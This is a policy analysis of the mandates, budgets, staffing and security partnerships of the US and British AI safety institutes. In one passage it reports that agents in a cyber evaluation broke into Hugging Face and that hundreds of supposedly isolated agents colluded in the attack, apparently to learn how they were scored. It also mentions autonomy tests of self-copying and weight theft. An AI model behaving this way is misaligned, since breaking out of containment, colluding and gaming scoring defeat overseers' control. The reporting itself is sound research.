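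Setting up the whole centre would cost $155 million to $275 million, at least ten times CAISI's 2026 funding. If CAISI dropped every duty unrelated to catastrophic risks, it would still save far too little to pay for the centre. Congress would have to provide the money separately, whatever remit it chose for the centre. Construction of the secure facility would start only after about a year of preparation.

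### Whether other harms use the same computing

The premise that computing power is scarce is weak for many of the harms that a catastrophe-only mandate would exclude. The British institute's research in these areas has included large experiments on persuasion, a study of how voters use chatbots for political information, and a pilot study of productivity at work. Such studies need many human participants but little computing power.

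Suppose 10,000 people each have a 20,000-token conversation with a chatbot. The experiment would use 200 million tokens, as many as two full-budget attempts at the long cyber attack. Those tokens would cost $800 at the Opus 5.5 price for new input, or $4,000 if they were all output. Paying each participant $10 would cost $100,000. Cancelling the experiment would therefore free a useful amount of money but very little computing power.

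Automated bias tests also need little computing power. Sending a model 100,000 job applications of 2,000 tokens each, identical except for the applicant's name, would use the same 200 million tokens. Research that trains models needs more. If an institute fine-tuned open models to see whether training made them more persuasive, the work would compete for GPUs with the research on protein models.

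Long agent runs need more computing power than other evaluations, and they are used mainly in cyber and autonomy testing. An institute limited to catastrophic risks would still do both kinds of testing, so the limit would do little to reduce the computing power it needs.

### The cost of keeping up

Supporters of a narrow mandate can reply that testing will cost more than today's prices suggest, because agent tests get longer as models improve. AISI compared agents with skilled humans on cyber and software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

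At $4 per million tokens, one attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $4,000, and ten attempts cost $40,000. Ten attempts at each of 25 such tasks would use up CAISI's implied $1 million. In another Epoch benchmark, MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and one recent model has already used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

Testing with a smaller token budget saves money but can lead officials to badly underestimate a model. AISI estimated the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human would need. The estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Extra accuracy is also expensive, because each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on AISI's cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage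 points.

New versions of a model add to the computing power needed for testing. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network that the earlier version could not, so one round of tests per model may not be enough. The institute also needs harder networks, now that both of its existing ones have been completed. It plans to add active monitoring and defences, which will probably make runs longer.

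Falling prices offset some of this growth. Anthropic charges $15 per million tokens of new input for the older Claude Opus 4.1, nearly four times its price for Opus 5.5. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that evaluations are getting cheaper to run, even as models become able to use more tokens productively.

Better statistics can also reduce the computing power that testing needs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends repeated trials once the result is precise enough. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. The reduction may be smaller in tests for dangerous abilities, because the method stops later when a model rarely succeeds and each success matters. Cheaper tokens and fewer trials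 do not shorten a single long run, and AISI says that rapid releases leave less time for testing.

The reply is therefore strongest for cyber and autonomy testing, where agents can check their own work and benefit from longer runs. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. Tests of bias or emotional dependence are probably more like HealthBench than like hacking tests, since a chatbot has no quick way to check whether it has treated someone unfairly. If so, they will still need little computing as models improve. Fraud tests are more likely to compete for computing. AISI has tested how text-based models help with fraud, but testing an agent that runs a scam for a week could take billions of tokens per attempt.

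## Whether adding harms makes an institute shallower

An institute that takes on more harms could become shallower in two ways. Its staff might give less attention to catastrophic risks, or they might be split among so many teams that none is big enough to find anything. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the first problem, how people divide their attention, starting with individual employees.

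### Work that is hard to measure

A teacher paid according to her pupils' test scores has a reason to teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce a model of workers who have several tasks and whose effort the employer cannot see. They showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus when some of the work is hard to measure, because a bonus for the measurable part draws attention away from the rest.

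An employer who can't reward the main task well can also forbid the tasks that compete with it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for an hour on the main task is

α = p / (1 + rσ²/s)

where p is the value of that hour to the employer, σ² is the random error in measuring performance, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and s is how strongly the worker's hours respond to pay. As the error grows, the reward shrinks, because a bonus tied to a poor measure is mostly a lottery.

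Suppose an hour of the main task is worth 2 to the employer, and t hours of a side task are worth 8√t to the worker. The worker will do the side task until another hour of it brings in less than an hour of the main task pays. If performance on the main task is easy to measure and the employer pays the full 2, the worker spends 4 hours on the side task, gaining 16 while the employer loses 8 in work. If measurement error leads the employer to pay only 0.5, the worker spends 64 hours on it, gaining 64 while the employer loses 128. The employer should therefore allow the side task when the reward is 2 and ban the same task when the reward is 0.5.

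Here the theory comes closest to supporting a narrow mandate. The quality of a virology test is hard to measure, since the danger it tests for may never arrive, but published studies are easy to count. If ministers reward an institute for visible output, its staff may shift towards work that produces it. A minister who can't tell good virology from bad might then be right to ban the institute's other work.

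But the side tasks in this part of the model, such as personal phone calls in office hours, benefit only the worker, while a test for bias benefits the public. For tasks the employer wants, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the hard-to-measure ones to one worker and the easy-to-measure ones to another, which an institute could do by setting up separate teams. They also left out tasks that make each other easier, and they admitted that their model "caricatures" how employers group tasks into jobs.

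The same reasoning applies inside a catastrophe-only institute, where staff might drift from biology to cyber because cyber results are easier to check. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written for 2025, deliberately leaves out the details of the institute's work on "dual-use science", so a public record full of cyber results could be due to secrecy rather than drift.

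The theory also depends on what motivates the staff. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) found that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from neglecting less-rewarded tasks, but have less reason to do so when workers are motivated by moral standards. People who gave up most of their pay to join the British institute are probably motivated by more than their performance reviews.

### Unclear missions and secondary goals

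Civil servants rarely earn large bonuses, but they do care about their careers. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) modelled officials who work hard to build a reputation. In their model, having several missions weakens that incentive, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which ones the agency is pursuing. If a minister can't tell whether a thin biology report reflects poor work or a decision to concentrate on fraud, the virologists have less to gain from working harder. Agencies with several missions also get less autonomy in the model.

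These results support a clear mandate at least as much as a narrow one. An institute could cover six domains and still have a clear mandate if it published the list and named a team for each. Kyle's remit is narrower but loosely worded, so outsiders can't tell how much work on bias continues. Clarity probably matters most to staff on short appointments, who will soon need a reputation with another employer.

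No public body has only one goal. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson argued that legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups largely control an agency's money, staff and goals, so its managers attend to these constraints more than to its tasks. Every US federal agency has to consider the environment, reduce paperwork and answer freedom of information requests, whatever its main job. CAISI would have those duties under any mandate, and covering fewer risks would not free it from hiring rules or from needing political permission to publish.

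In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber extends the theory from workers to whole agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. Some observers have accused the US Forest Service of putting timber before its other duties. Timber is easier to count than rare species, which are often hard to find. An agency may neglect the goal that is harder to measure even if its staff share Congress's aims. But if work on one goal makes another easier, the agency has a reason to do more of both.

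Biber expects an agency to neglect its secondary goals, meaning those that interfere with what people see as its main purpose. In an institute that recruited its staff to work on bioweapons and rogue agents, the secondary goals would be addressing bias and emotional dependence. The institute might therefore keep its work on catastrophic risks deep and do the added work badly. That would be a good reason to assign the other harms to another body, but supporters of a narrow mandate give a different one.

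Splitting an agency is also difficult when its goals are closely connected. Biber suggests that another agency could comment on the goal being neglected or have the power to block decisions that ignore it, though the second option has greater drawbacks.

### Evidence from other agencies

Chun and Rainey (2005) tested parts of the theory on American agencies in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*. They compared four kinds of ambiguity (unclear missions, unclear instructions, unclear ways of judging success, and unclear priorities) with federal employees' answers to a survey in 2000. Agencies with unclear instructions or unclear ways of judging success scored lower on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Unclear priorities, the closest of the four to having too many goals, were associated with lower managerial effectiveness.

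The survey can't show that ambiguity caused the poor performance, since badly run agencies may also write vague goals. It relied on employees' opinions of performance, which may be a poor guide to the depth of an agency's technical work. The relationship also may not hold for all kinds of work. Preliminary results in *The Effects of Program Type and Goal Ambiguity On Performance* linked some forms of ambiguity to performance in certain types of government programme but not in others.

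In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Christopher Carrigan (2018) studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. The main reason seems to have been conflict between programmes. Agencies with many programmes were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, which left staff unsure of the agency's priorities.

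The Minerals Management Service is the best-known example. It regulated offshore drilling, promoted it, and collected revenue from it, until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 led the Interior Department to break it up. The Social Security Administration had a similar shock in the late 1970s, when it began judging disability claims and staff who were used to grateful clients had to turn some of them away.

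An institute that tests a model for both bias and virology doesn't face this conflict, because both times it is looking for faults in a company's product. CAISI is more exposed to it, because it tests American companies' models for dangers and its other duties include defending those companies against foreign regulation. If Carrigan is right, removing that duty would help CAISI more than shortening its list of harms.

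Even when tasks have conflicting goals, splitting them between agencies isn't always justified. In his doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) measured performance with scores from the White House budget office. Regulators that also had other kinds of work did worse on average, but he concluded that keeping the work in one agency could still be better than dividing it, since conflicting tasks may need a lot of coordination. Neither study shows how much depth an institute would lose by adding a six-person team to study chatbots, because an American programme is much larger than that.

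### A model with 28 staff

The size of teams is easier to reason about with numbers. Suppose an institute has 28 technical staff, roughly what CAISI could afford in 2026. Each domain needs eight people just to build and maintain its tests, and only those beyond the eight produce findings. Their returns diminish, so that four times as many extra people produce twice the depth. For a team of n people,

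depth = √(n − 8),

and any team of eight or fewer has a depth of zero.

If the institute divides its staff equally among k domains that share nothing, its total depth is √(28k − 8k²). A single domain reaches a depth of 4.5. Two domains reach 2.4 each, for a slightly higher total of 4.9. With three domains the total falls to 3.5, and with four, each team has only seven people and the institute finds nothing.

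If six of the eight people in a minimum team do work that any domain could use, such as building agents, running the software and analysing results, the institute can put those six in a shared platform team. The first domain still needs eight people before it produces findings, but each further domain needs only two more. The total becomes √(22k − 2k²).

| Domains | Depth of each, no sharing | Total, no sharing | Depth of each, shared platform | Total, shared platform |
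|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

Without sharing, the model supports a much narrower mandate than advocates of a narrow mandate want. An institute of 28 could not cover chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and would have to drop at least one, preferably two. Anyone who believes CAISI can do useful work in all four must think either that its teams share a lot or that the minimum team is smaller than eight. With a minimum of five and no sharing, four domains would be possible, although three would give the highest total.

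With the shared platform, the total rises until the institute covers five domains, but the depth of each one falls. Which matters more depends on how officials use the findings. If even a rough warning about any risk is useful, the institute should cover five or six domains. If officials can't base a decision on findings with a depth below 2, it should stop at three.

A larger institute can cover more domains. With 100 technical staff, a minimum team of eight and no sharing, the total is highest at six domains, each with a depth of 2.9. The British institute is about that size, and its research agenda lists six risk domains. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but the comparison shows that a list far too long for CAISI could suit its British counterpart.

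### When a fifth domain is worth adding

The table gives every domain equal weight, which few supporters of a narrow mandate would accept. If the 28-person institute has its platform and covers the four catastrophic risks, it needs six people for the platform and two for each domain. That leaves 14 to produce findings, so its best total is √(14 × 4), or about 7.5.

A fifth domain, say bias, takes f of those 14 before it yields anything, and a unit of depth there is worth w times a unit on a catastrophic risk. If the institute divides the remaining people in the best possible way, its total becomes

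√((14 − f) × (4 + w²)).

If work on bias, the fifth domain, needs two people to start (f = 2), adding it is worthwhile only if a finding about bias is worth more than 82% as much as an equally deep finding about a catastrophic risk (w > 0.82). That threshold falls to 55% if the work needs only one person to start. It rises to 126% if the work needs four, and to 231% if it can't use the platform and needs all eight.

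This is a better argument for a narrow mandate than the point that more teams leave fewer staff on each. Even if its teams share a good deal, a small institute should turn down a new domain unless it is nearly as important as the ones it has. Someone who thinks a chance of mass death matters ten times as much as biased hiring software would keep the list at four domains.

The result reverses if the new domain comes with its own staff. Then f is zero, none of the 14 has to move, and any finding about bias is a gain. Britain may be in this situation, unless the new work also takes up the platform team's time. An institute could check by recording how many hours its engineers spend on each domain, which would measure dilution better than a list of its research topics.

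### An expensive minimum in biology

The minimum varies by domain, and a randomised laboratory trial of biological uplift, published in 2026, shows how high it can be. Some of the trial's 153 novices had access to AI models, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

If the two groups were about the same size, four people finished in one and five in the other. The estimated uplift is slightly below zero, but with so few successes, the true figure could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the number of novices who finish, which officials would want to know about.

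To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, making the whole trial more than four times as large. Each participant needs bench space, materials, supervision and a safe version of the task. The minimum useful budget is therefore high, and an institute that stopped after the first 20 novices would have spent a lot of money and learned almost nothing about uplift.

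Testing newer models also means paying for another trial. The trial used models from mid-2025, and better ones were available by the time the results came out. Cyber testers can run an old test on a new model for a few thousand dollars, but a laboratory trial has to start again with new novices. Cheaper tests, such as written questions on laboratory methods, can provide some of the missing evidence, but they can't show whether a novice could do the work by hand.

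Supporters of a narrow mandate therefore have their best case for protecting staff and money in biology. But the trial also shows that a narrow institute may not produce a clear answer. If an institute can't afford a trial with more than 600 novices, dropping its other work may improve how the trial is run but still leave it too small.

### Whether the four domains belong together

In the model, whether adding harms makes an institute shallower depends on how much the domains share, and cyber and autonomy share the most. The AI Security Institute has a team that builds general-purpose agents for both. Its autonomy tests, which include whether an AI model can copy itself across the internet, often use simulated websites and networks like those in a cyber test. The autonomy team also planned to work with the cyber team to test whether an AI model could break into a developer's systems and steal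 model weights.

Events in July 2026 brought the two domains even closer. Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the evaluation scored the agents.

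AISI's 122 runs from the same month, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, were also cyber tests. In both cases, the runs produced evidence about autonomy. A cyber team that recorded only whether the agents reached their target would have missed the more alarming result, and an autonomy team without access to the runs would have had nothing to study. An institute could hardly drop either domain without weakening its work on the other.

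The incidents also show a drawback of sharing that the model leaves out. If every agent test runs on the same platform, a weakness in its containment affects all of them, and the institute may have to stop work in several domains while it fixes the problem.

Biology gains less from the shared platform. The British agenda lists dual-use science among the domains that benefit from better elicitation, and the team that attacks safeguards works with it too. But a simulated network can't show whether a laboratory step would work. Chemistry has much the same problem and needs different specialists. Judged by how much work they share, the catastrophic risks look like one closely related pair and two domains that mostly need their own experts.

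Some harms outside the list are closer to that pair than biology is. To measure how well an AI reads and manipulates people, the British institute's human influence team designed a game in which a detective questions another player to discover the player's gender. The AI can take either role. The agenda describes these behaviours as a critical link in the chain of events leading to loss of control, and predicts that the team's expertise will help with work on cyber-attacks that rely on tricking people. A strict catastrophe-only mandate might allow this game as autonomy research but forbid the same researchers from using it to study emotional dependence.

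Other methods can also be shared between work on catastrophic risks and work on other harms. In 2025 the cyber and criminal misuse teams both planned uplift experiments with the same basic design as the biology trial, so people who learn to recruit participants and analyse results for one team can help the others. But fraud and laboratory work are very different subjects, so the experiments still need separate experts to write the tasks and mark the answers.

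The early work on criminal misuse suggests that an institute should not rely too much on sharing methods between harms. The institute wrote a set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, sent them to various models, and used another model to grade the answers. This probably took little staff time, because it reused familiar methods. But the tests were limited to text and to a single request at a time, and they measured only whether a model complied, not whether its answer would make anyone better at committing the crime. The institute planned to improve the tests, which would use up some of the staff time that sharing methods had saved.

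### Britain's two new bodies

The British government has decided to put some related work elsewhere, including in a new AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury describes the lab's job as using AI to detect and monitor biological threats, so it does not appear to take over the institute's work of testing whether a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and Google DeepMind and the biology company Basecamp Research will be partners.

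The division between the lab's work and the institute's may become less clear. According to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, the lab will also identify risks that could arise as AI systems become more powerful, and the government has yet to give further details of the lab's remit. If the lab began to test models, the institute could hand over its laboratory trials and keep the work on elicitation and safeguards. Britain would then have a single place with the staff and laboratory space for a large trial, but the lab would depend on the institute for models with their safeguards removed, unless developers supplied them directly.

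The National Agentic Security Unit splits the work on autonomy differently. The institute will continue to test what agents can do, while the unit investigates rogue incidents and, as Professional Security reports, responds to them. A separate investigator makes sense when the institute's own tests can cause an incident, as the 122 runs did. It also creates the coordination problem that Carrigan described. The investigators will need people who can read long agent records and understand the test environment, and many of the people in government with those skills currently work at the institute.

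## What national-security partners supply and what they ask

An institute can hire a virologist and rent processors, but it depends on security agencies for secrets about weapons programmes. Supporters of a narrow mandate expect those agencies to share more with an institute that studies little besides catastrophic risks.

### What a civilian institute lacks

The open literature describes many steps in making a chemical or nuclear weapon, most of them routine. Weapons scientists know which few have stopped real programmes, and intelligence officers may know which groups are trying to get past them. A model that helps with those few steps is dangerous. Testers without this knowledge might spend months checking whether a model can explain basic chemistry.

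Marking the model's answers is harder still, because the answer key is secret. A weapons scientist who told an uncleared engineer that an answer was right would be confirming the secret to him. People with security clearances therefore have to do the marking, at a site where the answers can stay on computers cut off from outside networks.

US law is another obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government has long held that this applies even to information a private person works out. A company that got its own model to produce a correct design might have no legal right to keep that design.

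An institute needs this help more for some risks than for others. Cyber testers can build their own targets, although the National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows of unpublished flaws and methods. Much of virology is published in journals. Security agencies have less to offer on autonomy risk, because the evidence comes mostly from the AI companies and the institutes' own tests. An institute would need the most help with nuclear weapons, but they aren't among the four risks in a catastrophe-only mandate or on CAISI's list of example risks.

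### How a weapons agency made a test it could share

The best-documented case involves a company, Anthropic, rather than an institute. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get Claude to reveal dangerous nuclear information in a secure environment. They could judge its answers because they already knew the secret information.

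The NNSA then had to give Anthropic something useful without revealing the secrets. Its staff listed indicators that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see. An indicator describes a suspicious question without giving the correct answer. The real list isn't public, but a student might ask why reactors need enriched uranium, while someone planning a weapon might keep returning to quantities and ways of avoiding inspectors.

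Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, software that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so the two sides tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and they repeated the test.

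In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8% of all labels. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 harmful and 81 benign. Even with no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.

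Even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong in real use, where nearly everyone is harmless. Suppose 100,000 people discuss nuclear topics with a chatbot and 100 of them want a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it also flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East prompted questions about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic cleared these through a further step that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for live traffic, and the NNSA's checks covered only the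 invented prompts.

An institute without security clearances could run the same kind of prompts against any company's safeguards. It would learn whether the safeguards detect a dangerous conversation, but not whether the model can correctly explain how to build a weapon. To find that out, it would have to send the model's answers to cleared scientists for marking, and might get back only a single score for the whole set.

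CAISI's biology test has a similar limit. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how often models answered sensitive biological questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. CAISI doesn't say why, but checking accuracy would require scarce experts regardless of secrecy rules, so the reason may be staffing more than security clearances.

### TRAINS and the British partnerships

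CAISI gets much of its specialist help through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce it chairs. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the other members as the NSA; the Departments of Energy, War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. Homeland Security's membership includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and utilities. Between them, these bodies employ nuclear scientists, professional hackers and biomedical researchers whom a centre with funding for 33 posts could not hire.

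The TRAINS taskforce's job is to organise joint research and testing, use its members' expertise to improve evaluations, and pass the findings to national-security agencies that can use them. CAISI is the hub, but its mandate gives it the lead only on what NIST calls "unclassified evaluations". Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, where it would depend on its partners for classified information and usually for facilities. If an agency left TRAINS, CAISI would lose that agency's specialists and could do little about it.

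Britain's institute partners mostly with individual bodies. Kyle told the Commons committee in February 2025 that the institute's scientists worked closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science. The institute draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, on cyber risk. It also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and with the Home Office on crime.

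People also move between these bodies. Adam Beaumont, the institute's former interim director, came from GCHQ. A director with that background knows whom to ask and understands the rules on secrets, which may speed up cooperation more than a formal agreement would. But this arrangement is fragile because it depends on who is director, and by September the institute had a different one, Henry de Zoete.

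### Why security agencies might prefer a narrow body

Advocates of a narrow mandate seldom explain why security agencies would welcome it. Kyle described both the partnerships and the narrower remit in the same letter, but he didn't claim that any partner had asked for the change. Any explanation therefore has to start from how such agencies work.

Someone with a security clearance may see a secret at that level only if they need it for a particular job. This "need-to-know" rule applies to each person, so a psychologist who studies chatbots wouldn't gain access to weapons secrets by working in the same building as a cleared chemist. A broad institute can therefore keep its secrets as well as a narrow one if it separates its teams.

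Separate teams give up the savings of a shared platform, but some engineers on a shared platform would need access to several agencies' secrets. An agency might object to that, but its objection would apply at least as strongly to an institute that covers chemical, biological and cyber risks on one platform. Each of those subjects has its own secrets, while adding a study of bias would bring in no new ones. The need-to-know rule is therefore a better argument for separating teams than for limiting which harms an institute studies.

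Broad work also brings in more outsiders. Research on job loss or emotional dependence needs university partners, survey companies and members of the public, and each new visitor or shared computer is a security concern. Yet the NSA belonged to TRAINS even though CAISI has agreements for sharing data and tests with METR, Carnegie Mellon University and others, plus more than 290 organisations in NIST's AI consortium.

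Political controversy is probably the best reason for an agency to avoid working with an institute that has a broad mandate. Intelligence agencies serve whichever party wins, and the parties disagree sharply about some of the harms a broad mandate covers. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. An agency that had tied its testing programme to an institute known for work on those topics might have had to start again with another partner.

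But the same plan called for NIST to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. This is research into political speech, and CAISI did it while chairing the taskforce. American security agencies evidently accept politically charged research when the government in office approves of it. If they object to any topics, it would be to those the government disfavours, and a minister can't predict which those will be in five years.

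### Whether breadth has ever cost an institute its partners

There seems to be no public case of a security agency refusing to work with an AI institute because the institute also studied bias, jobs or misinformation. Such a refusal would probably happen in private, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. But there are several known examples of security agencies cooperating with bodies that also did many other things.

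Britain's institute had a broad formal mandate from November 2023 to February 2025. In a letter sent ten days after he announced the new name, Kyle described the work with the defence laboratory as already under way and said the institute would "continue to work closely" with its partners. The laboratory had presumably been cooperating while the institute's official priorities still included biased outputs and effects on democracy. Supporters of a narrow mandate can answer that the defence scientists judged the institute by its staff's actual work, which may have been mostly about security from the start. If so, a broad mandate on paper is harmless as long as the security work is good.

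The partnership with the Home Office is harder to reconcile with the narrow view, because the institute gained it by taking on fraud and child sexual abuse, which a strict catastrophe-only mandate would exclude. Adding a harm to the mandate can bring in a partner who cares about that harm, along with the partner's data and investigators.

The NNSA worked for more than a year with Anthropic, which is even broader than any institute because it sells a general-purpose chatbot to the public. The comparison is imperfect because the NNSA had to deal with Anthropic if it wanted to test Claude, while it can choose whether to deal with an institute. The NNSA also had another reason to cooperate, since the partnership was about finding ways to use Claude safely in top-secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

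A partner that is also a customer may want a test to end in approval. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, raised this problem when Britain renamed its institute. She warned that work with the defence laboratory could lead to superficial checks "under the banner of security" that clear models for military use before they are ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from the companies. She cited no test that the institute had softened, but a mandate built around security partners makes this conflict of interest more likely.

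### The executive order and the halt on publication

In the United States, President Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of creating "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. His executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave them 60 days to do so. It required them to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but did not mention CAISI.

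The process does not cover biological weapons, chemical weapons or autonomy. Models that pass a threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government can have up to 30 days of access to such a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

Nothing in its text stops CAISI from publishing. Assessments are to go to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, took this to mean that the director decides who sees the assessments. More likely, the director decides which models count as covered, since the previous sentence's main task is setting that threshold.

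The halt came about a week later, apparently by word of mouth. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. While finishing the order, White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of new agreements with developers. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies.

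No official has given an on-the-record reason for the halt. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and working closely together, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The newspaper linked the decision to alarm about models such as Mythos that can carry out cyberattacks. The halt may also have had a practical reason, since a published CAISI score might have revealed something about the secret threshold the NSA was setting, or contradicted it.

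The same report describes a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more, and the order was a victory for them. Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo published the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

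CAISI's experience is a serious problem for the idea that a narrow focus wins over security agencies. The agencies cared about every harm on CAISI's short list, but they built a rival process anyway. The short list may even have made this easier, because an institute is simpler to replace if it does only what security agencies also want to do. One case can't prove that, and CAISI's small budget and its troubles with the White House over Anthropic may explain as much of what happened.

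Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, and his office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He called the NSA's expertise critical and didn't oppose its role, but asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside the agency and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Both CAISI assessments he cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

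### One assessment in July

CAISI's next public assessment also covered a Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai. The report is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released a summary on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. It is not known whether the letter had anything to do with the assessment.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. One of CAISI's cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

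The comparison makes the halt look odd, because it was apparently acceptable to publish a score for Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed the White House, in a report about a Chinese competitor. CAISI ran the three American models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, so the score measures what an attacker could do with the model.

The GLM-5.2 report alone is weak evidence that the centre had resumed normal publication. The AI Action Plan calls for public evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", so the report may have been an exception that suited government policy. AP reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the public reports had stopped. In late November, the GLM-5.2 report was still the only item under news on the centre's page.

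The new testing process is even less visible. In August the White House went ahead with the voluntary framework but kept the standards for judging models classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework itself was still not public. Later that month, Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had tested them.

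### Weighing secrecy against public findings

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. Criminals could use a report that ranks models by their skill at building attacks to choose a model, and if a report describes how testers got past a safeguard, they could copy the method until the developer fixes the flaw. Test questions need protection too, because developers could train their models on published ones and make later scores meaningless. CAISI presumably keeps its 30 malicious cyber requests and its biology questions private for at least some of these reasons.

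The GLM-5.2 report suggests that an institute can protect all of this and still publish a good deal. It includes scores, margins of error and the settings for each test, but no working attack or list of harmful questions. The ranking of models is the riskiest part, though a criminal could learn much the same from the developers' announcements.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. CAISI disclosed that it used a special prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also noted that its results on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. Outside experts can take these details into account or argue that CAISI should have run the tests differently, but an official who sees only a classified score can't, and may think the score is more precise than it is.

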